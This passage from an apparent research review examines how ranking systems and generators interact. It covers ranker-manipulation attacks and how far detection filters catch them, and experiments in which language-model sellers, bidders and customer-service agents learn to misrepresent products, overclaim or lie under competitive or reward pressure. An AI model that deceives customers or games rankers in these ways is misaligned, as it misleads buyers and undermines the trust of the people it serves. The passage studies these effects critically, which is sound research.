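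In each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first ranked the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order. A logistic regression then compared the top tenth of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, number of headings and density of citations. The top tenth's averages on the five features that best separated the two groups became the targets. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the documents outside the top tenth towards those targets, with instructions to preserve the facts. Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Using a different developer's model for each job reduced the risk that a model would favour its own writing.

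The table compares the documents before any rewriting with those after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs. Similarity is how close in meaning documents for the same query are, on average. The last column gives the correlation between a document's quality and its closeness to the current winners' profile.

| Domain | Quality | Similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 | 0.110 → 0.063 |
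| Video games | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 | 0.129 → 0.062 |
| Books | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 | 0.022 → 0.004 |
| Web | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 | 0.202 → 0.095 |
| News | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 | 0.164 → 0.060 |
| Debate | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 | 0.104 → 0.039 |

The correlation between the winners' profile and quality fell by 0.068 on average, while quality and diversity changed little. But even in the best case, the correlation was weak before anyone had optimized for the profile.

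The decline was also less steady than the endpoints suggest. In news, the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, so an experiment that stopped there would have found a decline in only five domains. In a variant of the debate experiment with almost the same share of rewriting, the correlation before the first rewrite was 0.050, compared with 0.104 in the main runs. Rewriting could not have caused this difference, which is nearly as large as the average decline.

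The controls are of limited help. The comparison with randomly chosen target features, which pointed to the pursuit of rank as the main cause in news and retail, is less informative in debate. The correlation there rose by 0.014, but it had started at just 0.009, so there was almost no correlation to lose. Gao and colleagues also ran a control without rewriting in retail and debate and found that the documents' similarity stayed exactly the same. This was inevitable because the documents did not change, and it has no bearing on the correlation.

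Average scores for single pages can fail to show a loss that appears when a model combines the pages into an answer. In the web domain, average quality fell by only 0.08 points, but the answers that the ranker's model wrote from the pages covered 15 percentage points less of a checklist of what a full answer should mention. Coverage changed much less in the other question-answering domains, falling 3 percentage points in news and rising 3 in debate.

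A separate model checked 3,472 of the rewrites and found invented content in 3.4% of them, although the instructions forbade it. A document that never wins goes through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If each rewrite independently carries the same risk, about 18% of such documents would have content invented in at least one rewrite. The quality scores are also imperfect. When three people rated 60 of the documents, their ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the model's.

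### When competitors optimize too

Puerto and colleagues tested how well rewriting methods work when others use them too, by varying the share of documents that used a given method across the full *C-SEO Bench* collection of over 1,900 queries. They measured how much earlier a language model cited a document after the rewrite. Most methods had little effect even when only one document used them. Moving a document nearer the top of the list given to the model helped far more.

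The gains shrank as more documents used a method. This is partly because, when an answer cites every document, one can move up only if another moves down, so the average gain is zero once they all use the method.

Sourirajan and colleagues found larger effects with a different measure, a document's share of the text in the answer, weighted toward early sentences. Each query had five documents, so an even split would give each a score of 20. The researchers rewrote up to four competing documents using a mixture of existing methods, then compared ways of rewriting the fifth.

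A page left unchanged scored 20.0 when no competitors optimized and 18.0 on average across the different shares of optimizing competitors. On the same average, each of the 15 rewriting styles tested scored higher than leaving the page unchanged. But when all four competitors had optimized, a producer using just one of these styles scored below the 20.0 they would have had if nobody had optimized. Each producer therefore has a reason to rewrite, even when everyone rewriting leaves them worse off.

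Their own generator reads the competing pages before choosing a combination of styles. It scored 32.6 against unoptimized competitors and 11.4% less when all four had optimized, which made it the most resilient method they tested. But no competitor used the same generator or rewrote a second time in response. Its advantage would presumably shrink if every seller had it.

The gain in visibility came with a loss of faithfulness. Rewriting with Sourirajan and colleagues' generator lowered a language model's average rating of the content's faithfulness to its original source from 8.3 to 4.9, and raised its rating for coverage of key points from 6.6 to 7.5. The researchers describe this as an expected trade-off and point out that the faithfulness score penalizes true additions as well as invented ones, so a shop's operator would need to know which kind the generator was adding.

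All these tests assume that the rewritten page still reaches the model that writes the answer. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *SAGEO Arena*. They built a complete search system over 171,003 web pages, in which a page must match the query and then pass a second ranking before it can be cited. On average, ten methods of rewriting the main text lowered the share of pages that reached the top 20 search results from 58% to 53%, and the share that were cited from 50% to 47%. Rewriting often replaced the common words that people search for. When the search compared meanings instead of words, the drop at the first step was smaller, from 68% to 66%.

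Kim and colleagues' design makes losses somewhat more likely because they chose pages that had already made the top ten in the second ranking, so any change at that step, even a random one, could only push pages out. Still, the result helps explain why rewriting looks more effective in studies that give the model a fixed set of pages. Shopping was the only one of nine domains in which every method reduced citations, possibly because product pages are already well organized.

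### How strong and how detectable manipulation is

The studies so far mostly concern rewriting that a platform might tolerate. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared such rewriting with deliberate attacks on the ranker. It tested 15 methods on 729 products and documents, using the same instructions for every ranker. Its measure of rank gain is 1 if an item moves from last place to first and 0 if it doesn't move.

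The strongest method, which repeatedly tested its text against the ranker, gained 0.179 (about 1.6 places in a list of ten) and moved 24% of items into first place. The best ordinary rewriting style, which needs no access to the ranker, gained 0.125. Attacks that used the ranker's parameters gained at most 0.031, because they had to work under instructions that the attacker hadn't seen. An attacker who knew those instructions might do better. Otherwise, keeping the parameters secret seems to protect a platform less than one might expect, since sellers can learn more by watching how their pages rank.

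The size of these effects is much less certain than their order. The same rewriting style gained 0.082 with one ranker and 0.279 with another, and all four rankers were small or fairly old language models. When Nimase and colleagues rescored the texts from one earlier attack with their own evaluation script, the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. Gains reported by different studies are therefore hard to compare.

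A language model that looked for signs of manipulation could tell the effective methods' texts from ordinary descriptions fairly well on average, but it was less useful as a filter. At a setting that wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary descriptions, it caught 60% of the strongest method's texts when one model had written them, but only 22% when another had. In the second case, the filter reduced the method's gain from 0.177 to 0.136. Adding a filter for promotional words reduced the gain further, to 0.081, but the two filters together flagged 10% of ordinary descriptions. None of the attackers tried to evade the filters, and the filters did not adapt to the attackers, as a real platform's might.

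### Rankers that prefer AI-written text

In all of these experiments, the pages change but the ranker stays the same, so they show only half of the loop. They also cover a short period, since the longest lasted 30 rounds and several allowed only one rewrite. Retraining the ranker could weaken the effects, for instance if it stopped rewarding a style that every page had adopted. It could also strengthen them, if the ranker learned to prefer generated text as such.

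Research on retrievers, the rankers that pick candidate passages out of a large collection, makes the second possibility plausible. Early studies found that neural retrievers favour passages written by language models over human passages with the same meaning. The retrievers had already been trained on examples of relevant passages, so the studies couldn't separate the effects of that training from those of the retrievers' design.

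*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared retrievers before and after training. Before training, they had no consistent preference between human-written and AI-generated text. On a set of scientific claims, the retriever Contriever initially ranked the human version of the correct passage first for 27.7% of queries and the AI version first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant, the figures were 24.0% for the human version and 31.0% for the AI version.

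*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every dataset, although not always by a statistically significant margin, while results for the others varied. Three retrievers that had not been trained on such labels favoured AI text in 16 of 42 combinations of retriever and dataset, and in 38 after training on MS MARCO. Training sometimes reduced the preference where it was already strong.

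Huang and colleagues trace the preference to the relevance labels. Compared with other passages, those that people mark as relevant tend to be more predictable to a language model and to use slightly more specific words. AI-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same ways, so a retriever can learn to reward these traits along with relevance. Neither trait explains much by itself, since neither had a correlation with the retrievers' scores above 0.04 in absolute value. Xion and Nejdl likewise found that predictability, measured with the retriever's own network, matched relevance hardly better than chance.

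Not all other kinds of ranker share the preference. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that rankers that match words vary in which texts they favour. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model that graded documents for relevance showed no general bias towards rewritten versions, even though a model from the same family had rewritten them. This seems to conflict with the finding, mentioned earlier, that language models choosing between product descriptions favour those written by language models. Choosing between two texts may bring out a preference that grading doesn't, but the studies also used different models and texts.

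The result most relevant to the feedback loop comes from Xion and Nejdl, who found that training retrievers on passages rewritten by a language model produced a pronounced preference for AI text. A shop that retrains its assistant on a catalogue full of generated pages could strengthen the assistant's preference in the same way, which would give sellers who don't yet use a generator a reason to start. But the experiment covered only one round of training, used relevance labels instead of purchases, and did not have a generator rewrite its pages for the new retriever.

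## Experiments on whether competing for an audience makes language models deceive

In the cost model of deception, sellers make a false claim when the gain in rank outweighs the cost. A language model doesn't weigh costs this way, so an experiment is needed to test whether training it to win over an audience makes it less truthful.

Researchers first raised the question about chatbots trained on people's approval. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead their evaluators, and Williams and colleagues (2025) found that it can teach models to manipulate vulnerable users. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites both results. Later experiments studied markets in which several sellers compete for the same customer.

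### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the choices of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The researchers instructed the models to write persuasively while staying faithful to the source. They use "Moloch's bargain" to mean competitive success that undermines alignment, so that the model stops behaving as its developers intend.

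GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. One of the printed examples is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each source text, the competing model reasoned and wrote two drafts. Every character read both, wrote down some thoughts and picked a draft.

El and Zou used these responses in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the more popular draft and the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other draft. In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what all 20 characters had written about the two drafts. Unlike a choice between drafts, a comment can show which part of a pitch worked.

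They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on the test texts. All figures in the table are percentages. A win rate of 50 means no improvement, and the other rows show the share of outputs in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, found the behaviour.

| | Qwen untrained | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama untrained | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
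| Sales: win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
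| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten combinations of model and harm got worse under both training methods. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter with text feedback.

The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The abstract also pairs some results from different training runs. Its 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the accompanying 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. The rejection fine-tuning run raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The "increase in sales" is a 6.3-point gain in win rate, since every simulated customer had to buy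 one of the two products.

### What the judge counted

Only some of these measures concern deception. The populism measure is based on phrases such as "take back", and unsafe encouragement means glamorizing dangerous or illegal acts. Disinformation means any number that the source doesn't contain, whether or not it is false. This definition covers real errors, as in one printed example where the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. But it misses false claims that contain no number, such as a pitch's statement that a watch case was silicone when the description gave no material. Those are left to the misrepresentation measure, which is based on US consumer protection law.

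People checked the judge on 20 examples per measure and agreed with it on 16 to 18 of them. Twenty examples are too few to establish the judge's accuracy on rare behaviour. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches would probably make no mistakes on ten of those pitches, yet that error alone could produce a rate like Qwen's 0.91%. A constant error would cancel out when comparing the trained and untrained models, but not if the judge wrongly flagged livelier pitches more often.

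El and Zou ran the judge three times on each set of outputs, so their error margins reflect the judge's inconsistency but not chance differences between outputs or between training runs. By a rough calculation that treats the outputs as independent, only Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is clearly larger than chance would produce. The next clearest change is Llama's decrease on the same measure. Each of the other increases is weak evidence on its own, but together they are somewhat stronger evidence.

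A second experiment also suggests that the results are noisy. El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The instructions to the writing models didn't mention the audience, so the untrained models should have behaved as before. Yet Llama's untrained disinformation rate on social media was 5.86%, compared with 7.78% in the first experiment, a difference nearly as large as the effect of training.

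With this second audience, training again improved win rates, and misrepresentation and populism rose by averages of 18% and 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. On social media, disinformation fell in three of the four training runs. In the fourth, Qwen with text feedback, it rose from 2.70% to 4.79%, the same final rate as with the first audience. This increase is the most repeatable sign of harm in the study, but it comes from one model and one training method.

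### Whether competition was the cause

Fine-tuning can make a model less truthful regardless of how developers choose the training text. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes models whose truthfulness fell after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It fell by a similar amount after training on the same quantity of Reddit posts, so the cause wasn't specific to Moltbook. El and Zou's study lacks the equivalent control, a model trained on randomly chosen drafts instead of winning ones. This matters for Qwen's sales results, where misrepresentation rose by more than half in relative terms with rejection fine-tuning. The model won no more customers than before, so the rise, if real, brought no competitive advantage.

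The trained models also had no rivals that adapted. In training, each model's drafts competed with each other, and in testing the model competed with the version from before its training. Training on approval ratings for single drafts might have had the same effect, so the experiment is better evidence about optimizing for approval than about competition.

Deception flagged by the judge also can't explain most of the success. Flagged posts made up 4.79% of the posts by the most successful social media model. Even if they had won all their contests, each would have added only half a win compared with a tie, so together they would account for 2.4 of the 7.5 points that the model gained. For Llama's sales pitches with text feedback, the limit is 1.3 of 5.9 points.

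El and Zou also tested the Llama pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared 49 pairs of pitches, each with one pitch by the trained model and one by the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 judgments, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The statistical test understates the uncertainty because it treats the 925 judgments as independent, although they came from only 38 people and 49 pairs.

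This result supports using simulated shoppers to predict which pitches people find persuasive. It doesn't show whether people reward deception, because at the measured rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained misrepresentation.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models that compete for contracts and revise their strategies. In one scenario, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both conditions. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders write, and an auditor, who compares their statements with their true costs and abilities.

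The six models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often lied before any adaptation. When each bidder submitted a single proposal and the instructions didn't mention deception, between 84% and 94% of proposals contained at least one false claim. Explicit permission to deceive raised this to between 90% and 98%, but hardly changed the models' win rate, which rose from the equivalent of 17 contests in 300 to 20.

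Permission didn't raise average win rates in live debates between bidders either, but it couldn't have, because both sides received it and one side's win is the other's loss. Ying and colleagues conclude that restraint works better than indiscriminate lying, partly because Kimi's win rate against Qwen fell from 80% without permission to 66% with it. But Qwen had the same permission, and its win rate rose by 14 percentage points.

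In the adaptive version, one bidder reviewed a completed five-round session and its outcome, then rewrote its own instructions. Its parameters stayed the same, and its opponent did not adapt. Without any mention of deception, the average win rate across the six models then rose from 6% to 37%, and the share of messages containing a false claim rose from 48% to 63%. Four models now won more often with permission to deceive than without it, and two won slightly less often.

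It is unclear how much of the improvement came from lying. False claims per session rose only from 3.3 to 3.7, while wins increased sixfold. The bidder could have learned other things from its review, such as which requirement mattered most to the client. The win rates before adaptation are also puzzlingly low. In single-proposal contests, the two bidders' rates added up to at most 16%, although the printed instructions require the client to name a winner.

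Ying and colleagues also told some bidders to win honestly and others to deceive. After the honest guidance, Gemini won every contest in a sample of ten scenarios, but the auditor still found false claims in about 40% of messages. The total number of false claims per session rose to over five, compared with about 3.7 when bidders adapted without guidance. The paper interprets this increase as greater rhetorical effort, but it defines the measure as a count of false claims. These bidders put more false claims into fewer messages, so their success is weak evidence on whether honest bidders can win.

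Deceptive strategies transferred better than honest ones to nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after guidance to deceive, while Qwen won two thirds after guidance to be honest. The paper concludes from such results that deception is evolutionarily stable, which would mean no rare alternative strategy could do better against it and spread. Testing that would require a population of bidders over many generations, but in this experiment one bidder revised its instructions once.

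The paper infers from the bidders' written reflections that they lied deliberately. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues against this kind of inference about an earlier simulated stock trader. It argues that the trader's behaviour didn't establish an independent intention to deceive, because the prompt supplied the role and the pressure, and each deceptive statement influenced the text that followed. A shopper can be misled whether or not the model intends to deceive, but intent matters more for predicting what the same model would do under different instructions.

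### Training on profit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to bargain over cheap goods such as rice. The seller has a minimum price, the buyer has a higher maximum price, and the trained side's reward is its share of the gap between them. GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness).

Training the seller raised prices by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the algorithm, and lowered its honesty by up to 0.72 points. With one of the algorithms, the average price exceeded the buyer's maximum, so the buyer would have been better off with no deal. Training the buyer also lowered its honesty, by 0.35 points.

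Dishonesty increased along with profit, although nobody rewarded it directly. But the lies may not have caused the increase in profit. In the example that Miceli-Barone and colleagues print, the trained model changes its offers, while its messages stay almost as bland as before. Untrained models also misled their opponents without benefiting. When only one side knew both price limits, it was systematically dishonest but still got less than half of the gap between them.

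### Sellers built on current models

All the fine-tuned models described so far are small. El and Zou also tried GPT-4o-mini, which gained 8 points in sales with rejection fine-tuning, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked the election task as unsafe.

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) tested five production models as sellers, without further training. The products were real software tools for collecting data from Amazon or Instagram, ten for each platform. The researchers first ran every tool on 360 questions, so they knew what each could do. A buyer agent then chose a tool for each question using only short descriptions. Over 19 rounds, sellers saw their own tool's actual output, all current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The sellers' only stated objective was to be chosen more often.

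Tang and colleagues counted two kinds of exaggeration. A seller makes an unsupported claim when it names a type of data missing from the sample output it saw, and an overclaim when it names a type that the tool fails to return for most requests. Counting the two separately distinguishes dishonesty from a lack of information.

All five models came to claim more than their tools delivered, a process the researchers call toolflation. For Amazon tools, overclaims rose from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's final descriptions averaged 4.7 unsupported claims, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models and 0.5 in the vendors' original descriptions.

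With the four milder sellers, buyers did about as well as before, and often slightly better, because longer lists of data types helped them pick out the useful tools. With Gemini as the seller, the descriptions became so alike that buyers mostly took the first tool in the randomly ordered list. Their success rate on Amazon questions fell from almost 90% to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from choosing at random.

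When one added sentence asked Gemini to claim only what its tool returned, its exaggeration was mild. El and Zou's models had similar instructions throughout, and most of their harm measures still rose. Such an instruction may therefore restrain a model only until it is trained on sales.

Liu and colleagues found an even wider spread among 18 models in customer service. They first checked that an agent knew a customer was entitled to something, such as a refund, and then gave it a business reason to refuse without telling it to lie. When the customer was entitled, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never lied about it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in just over half of cases.

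Fine-tuning a few open models to favour the company didn't raise the frequency of lies beyond noise, while fine-tuning for honesty clearly lowered it. These results also conflict with the idea that commercial rewards inevitably increase lying. The training runs were small and the agents had no competitors, so stronger pressure could still have a different effect.

### From one round of training to a loop

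El and Zou trained each model only once, whereas a shop's sellers could keep retraining theirs. A simple calculation gives an idea of what repetition could do. Let f be the share of drafts that contain a false claim, and let q be the probability that the audience picks the false draft when only one of the two is false. Among the winning drafts, the share of false ones is

f² + 2f(1 − f)q.

For small f this is about 2qf, so selection increases deception only if q is above one half, and it can at most double the share each round. Suppose each new model exactly reproduces the mix of winning drafts, and 1.66% of drafts are false at the start. False drafts become the majority after six rounds if the audience always prefers them. If q is 0.56, their share reaches only about 5% after ten rounds, and if q is below one half, it shrinks.

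Qwen's disinformation rate nearly tripled in one round of text feedback, more than selection alone could produce in this calculation. Chance or a side effect of fine-tuning may have contributed, and neither would necessarily recur in the next round. A longer experiment would need to measure q, which can't be inferred from the overall win rate.

The simulated shoppers never receive the product, so a false claim earns as much as an equally attractive true one. This corresponds to p = 0 in the earlier model of late discovery, where nobody notices the deception before the operator retrains the ranker. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge to penalize fabrications. The simulation therefore probably overstates the long-run reward for deception where buyers discover it quickly, but less so where they never discover it.

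Liu and colleagues' simulated customers could check claims, and they lost trust when they caught a lie. Customers who started out distrustful caught 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most, while trusting customers caught 32%. The models lied about equally often to both groups, but they weren't learning from the results. A generator trained on sales would learn from them, so a sceptical audience could make it more honest. However, the researchers wrote the rules for how the customers' trust changed, and real shoppers may react differently.

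Training the audience doesn't necessarily make it sceptical. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained the buyer and seller together, rewarding each for its own profit. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 to 0.43 points and the buyer became slightly more trusting. In some conditions, up to 14% of the available gains were lost to failed deals. The buyer and seller shared trained parameters, which may have prevented the buyer from developing its own defences.

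In Tang and colleagues' market, the effect of retraining the buyer would depend on what the log recorded. If it recorded which tools had answered the question, the buyer would learn to ignore the descriptions, since identical descriptions can't predict which tool will work. Sellers would then gain nothing from inflated claims, but a seller with a good tool also couldn't use its description to show that the tool was better. If the log recorded only which tools buyers had chosen, the retrained buyer would learn to pick whatever came first in the list. Sellers' claims would again have no effect, and buyers would keep getting tools that don't work.

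## Measurements on deployed platforms

The experiments with language models used simulated shoppers or small groups of people. On deployed platforms, researchers have mostly measured one part of the loop at a time, such as the effect of ranking on clicks or the effect of clicks on what generators produce.

### How much ranking moves clicks

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined a measure of how far an operator can change people's behaviour. Let z(u) be the data that participant u produces now, and z_f(u) the data that u would produce if the operator took action f, such as deploying a different ranker. The operator's performative power P is the largest average change that any available action could cause:

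P = sup over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

The sensitivity L measures change per unit of the model's parameters, which outsiders can't see. The definition of P doesn't use those parameters, and the measured effect of a single action is a lower bound on P.

P also limits what an operator can gain by steering people instead of learning from them. A new model's average loss after deployment differs from its average loss on present data by at most ΛP, where Λ again limits how fast the loss can change with the data. An operator that retrains on present data therefore ends up with an average loss at most 2ΛP above the performative optimum. In a model of strategic classification, Hardt and colleagues found that personalized decisions increase a firm's power, while competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero.

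The participants in this definition can be viewers or content creators, and the best measurement so far concerns viewers. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that rearranged the results on Google and Bing before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly showed either the original page or a version that swapped two results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made about 57,000 clicks, almost all on Google.

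Moving Google's first result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut the rate by 27 percentage points. The effect was larger when other elements on the page drew attention. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was placed second on a page with advertisements and boxes than when it was placed first on a page without them.

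That last figure is the least certain. Such searches made up only 3.2% of the events, or fewer than 2,000 clicks, divided among seven versions of the page. The researchers had also recruited the participants personally. The effect of a two-place drop is better supported because the European Commission had reported a similar effect for the UK in its case against Google's shopping service.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tried were close to performatively stable. A search engine that retrained on raw click counts would thus tend to keep whatever order it started with. The clicks still contained some information about relevance, because Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did when moved there, but this could be detected only by swapping results at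 random.

How much a lower rank hurts a website also depends on the share of its visits that come from search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a search engine has much power over a site only if it both strongly influences clicks and supplies a large share of the site's traffic. If 60% of a site's visits came from Google, losing 66% of those would reduce its total visits by about 40%, which is a strong reason to rewrite its pages.

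Operators can measure the effect of a whole ranking update. Meta's *2026* (2026) reports that improvements to Facebook's feed and video ranking in the last quarter of 2025 raised views of unpaid posts by 7%. This increase fits the search experiment, but it doesn't show whether people saw better posts or only more of them.

### How producers respond to a ranking change

The best-known example of producers adapting followed Facebook's change to its feed in January 2018, which favoured posts that would lead to "meaningful social interactions". Most of what is known about how producers reacted comes from internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). Under the new scoring, a like was worth one point and a substantial comment 30.

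After Facebook changed its ranking algorithm, Jonah Peretti, then head of BuzzFeed, complained to the company that BuzzFeed's most divisive articles were doing best and that this pushed his staff to make more of them. Political parties in several European countries told Facebook's researchers that they had shifted towards attacking opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

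These accounts agree with each other and with the theory's predictions. But they come from the producers themselves, who had a reason to blame the algorithm, and the 80% is an estimate rather than a count. Poland also held local, European and national elections between October 2018 and October 2019, which could have made any party's posts more negative. A stronger test would be to classify the party's posts from before and after the change and compare them with what it published elsewhere.

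Facebook's researchers had measurements of what spread, and found that misinformation and toxic posts were unusually common among reshared posts. This could be true even if no publisher or party had changed what it wrote, because the finding concerns which posts people passed on.

X has since published new ranking weights that allow a better test. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, by Pan Li and Shuang Gao, reports that the weights published in August 2026 value a predicted reply at 5.0, compared with 13.5 in 2023. If producers adapt to the weights, posts written to attract replies should become less common. Li and Gao found that the new weights left the ranking nearly unchanged, but they simulated them on posts from 2024, so their result does not include any such adaptation. A before-and-after study would also require the date the new weights took effect, which may not be the date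 X published them.

### Generators trained on clicks

The evidence that companies train generators on platform feedback is much stronger. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text in several ways, and they choose which versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes training the small language model behind this tool to write text that gets more clicks.

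The training data came from past advertisements that had run with several texts but the same image, title and audience. A reward model was trained on pairs of these texts to predict which had the higher click rate. Reinforcement learning then trained the generator to write text that the reward model scored highly, with penalties for long text and for moving too far from the original model.

The researchers tested the click-trained model for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 US advertisers. They randomly assigned each advertiser's tool either that model or an earlier one that only imitated good advertisements. Advertisers with the click-trained model had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so it is fairly clear that the model increased clicks, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

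Better text may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more text variations, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. This gave Facebook's delivery system, which favours the variations that perform best, more to choose from. The gain therefore comes from the generator and the ranker together. It might shrink if every advertiser had the tool, because some of the extra clicks could otherwise have gone to other advertisers. The experiment didn't measure whether the text was accurate or whether the clicks led to more sales.

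It also covered less than one full cycle of the loop. The training data came from past advertisements, and Jiang and colleagues describe the procedure as a single round of offline learning. They suggest feeding the results of generated advertisements back into training as a next step.

*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that plans and produces video advertisements. The researchers showed TikTok users videos from a first version and trained the next version on the clicks. For each product, users saw one of 12 videos at random, and a video counted only after at least 1,000 views. Compared with the first version, the retrained generator raised the click rate by 2.72% and the rate at which clicks led to purchases or other conversions by 2.63%.

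So the generator had learned from people's responses to its own earlier output, but not from TikTok's ranker. Bu and colleagues bypassed the usual ranking both to collect the data and to test the result, because a ranker gives some videos more exposure than others, which distorts the comparison. Their results show what people click when exposure is equal, but not how the new videos would perform under the usual ranking or how that ranker would change after training on them.

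Even with equal exposure, clicks are a noisy measure of a video's quality. If 3% of viewers click, as in the Facebook test, 1,000 views yield about 30 clicks. Among 12 equally good videos, chance alone would typically give the most-clicked video about 39 clicks and the least-clicked about 21. The generator learned from such pairs of most- and least-clicked videos, so some of what it learned probably reflected chance. This may be one reason the reward model picked the video with more clicks in only 61% of new pairs.

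Bu and colleagues worried that the generator would learn to make clickbait, so they added a second reward model trained on human judgments of quality. After training on clicks alone, the generator's videos scored higher on this model than the first version's in 52% of comparisons, so quality held roughly steady by this measure. Adding the quality reward raised this to 56% and barely reduced predicted clicks. However, the quality model agreed with human raters only 70% of the time, and Bu and colleagues didn't report on clickbait in the live test.

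### A ranker and a generator learning from the same clicks

The system closest to the full loop is at the Chinese search company Baidu. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactor*, trained a generator of advertisement descriptions with three rewards: whether the text contains useful knowledge, whether the advertiser's page supports its claims, and how many clicks a separate model predicts. Baidu updates that click predictor daily with new user data. The generated descriptions then compete with other versions in a ranking stage that picks one combination of title, text and image for each user.

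The generator can revise a description for up to three turns, using written criticism from the models that check quality. Wei and colleagues report that early drafts can contain attractive but unsupported claims. For example, the first draft for a piano seller promised free shipping, which the seller's page didn't mention, and the next draft left this out. Between the second-to-last and the last turn, the share of descriptions that passed the check for support rose from 80% to 87%, while the predicted click rate fell only from 12.5% to 12.4%.

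Improving accuracy therefore caused little loss in predicted clicks. The 87% may be somewhat too high, because the evaluation used the same instructions for judging support as the training did, though with a different language model. Even at 87%, 13% of descriptions contain some unsupported content before further filtering. Baidu's filter caught all of the more than 10,000 descriptions that people had already marked as unsuitable. In daily use, it deleted 4.3% of health descriptions, although 14% of health descriptions had failed the support check in the offline test. This gap is a reason to check whether unsupported claims reached users, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the samples and standards differ.

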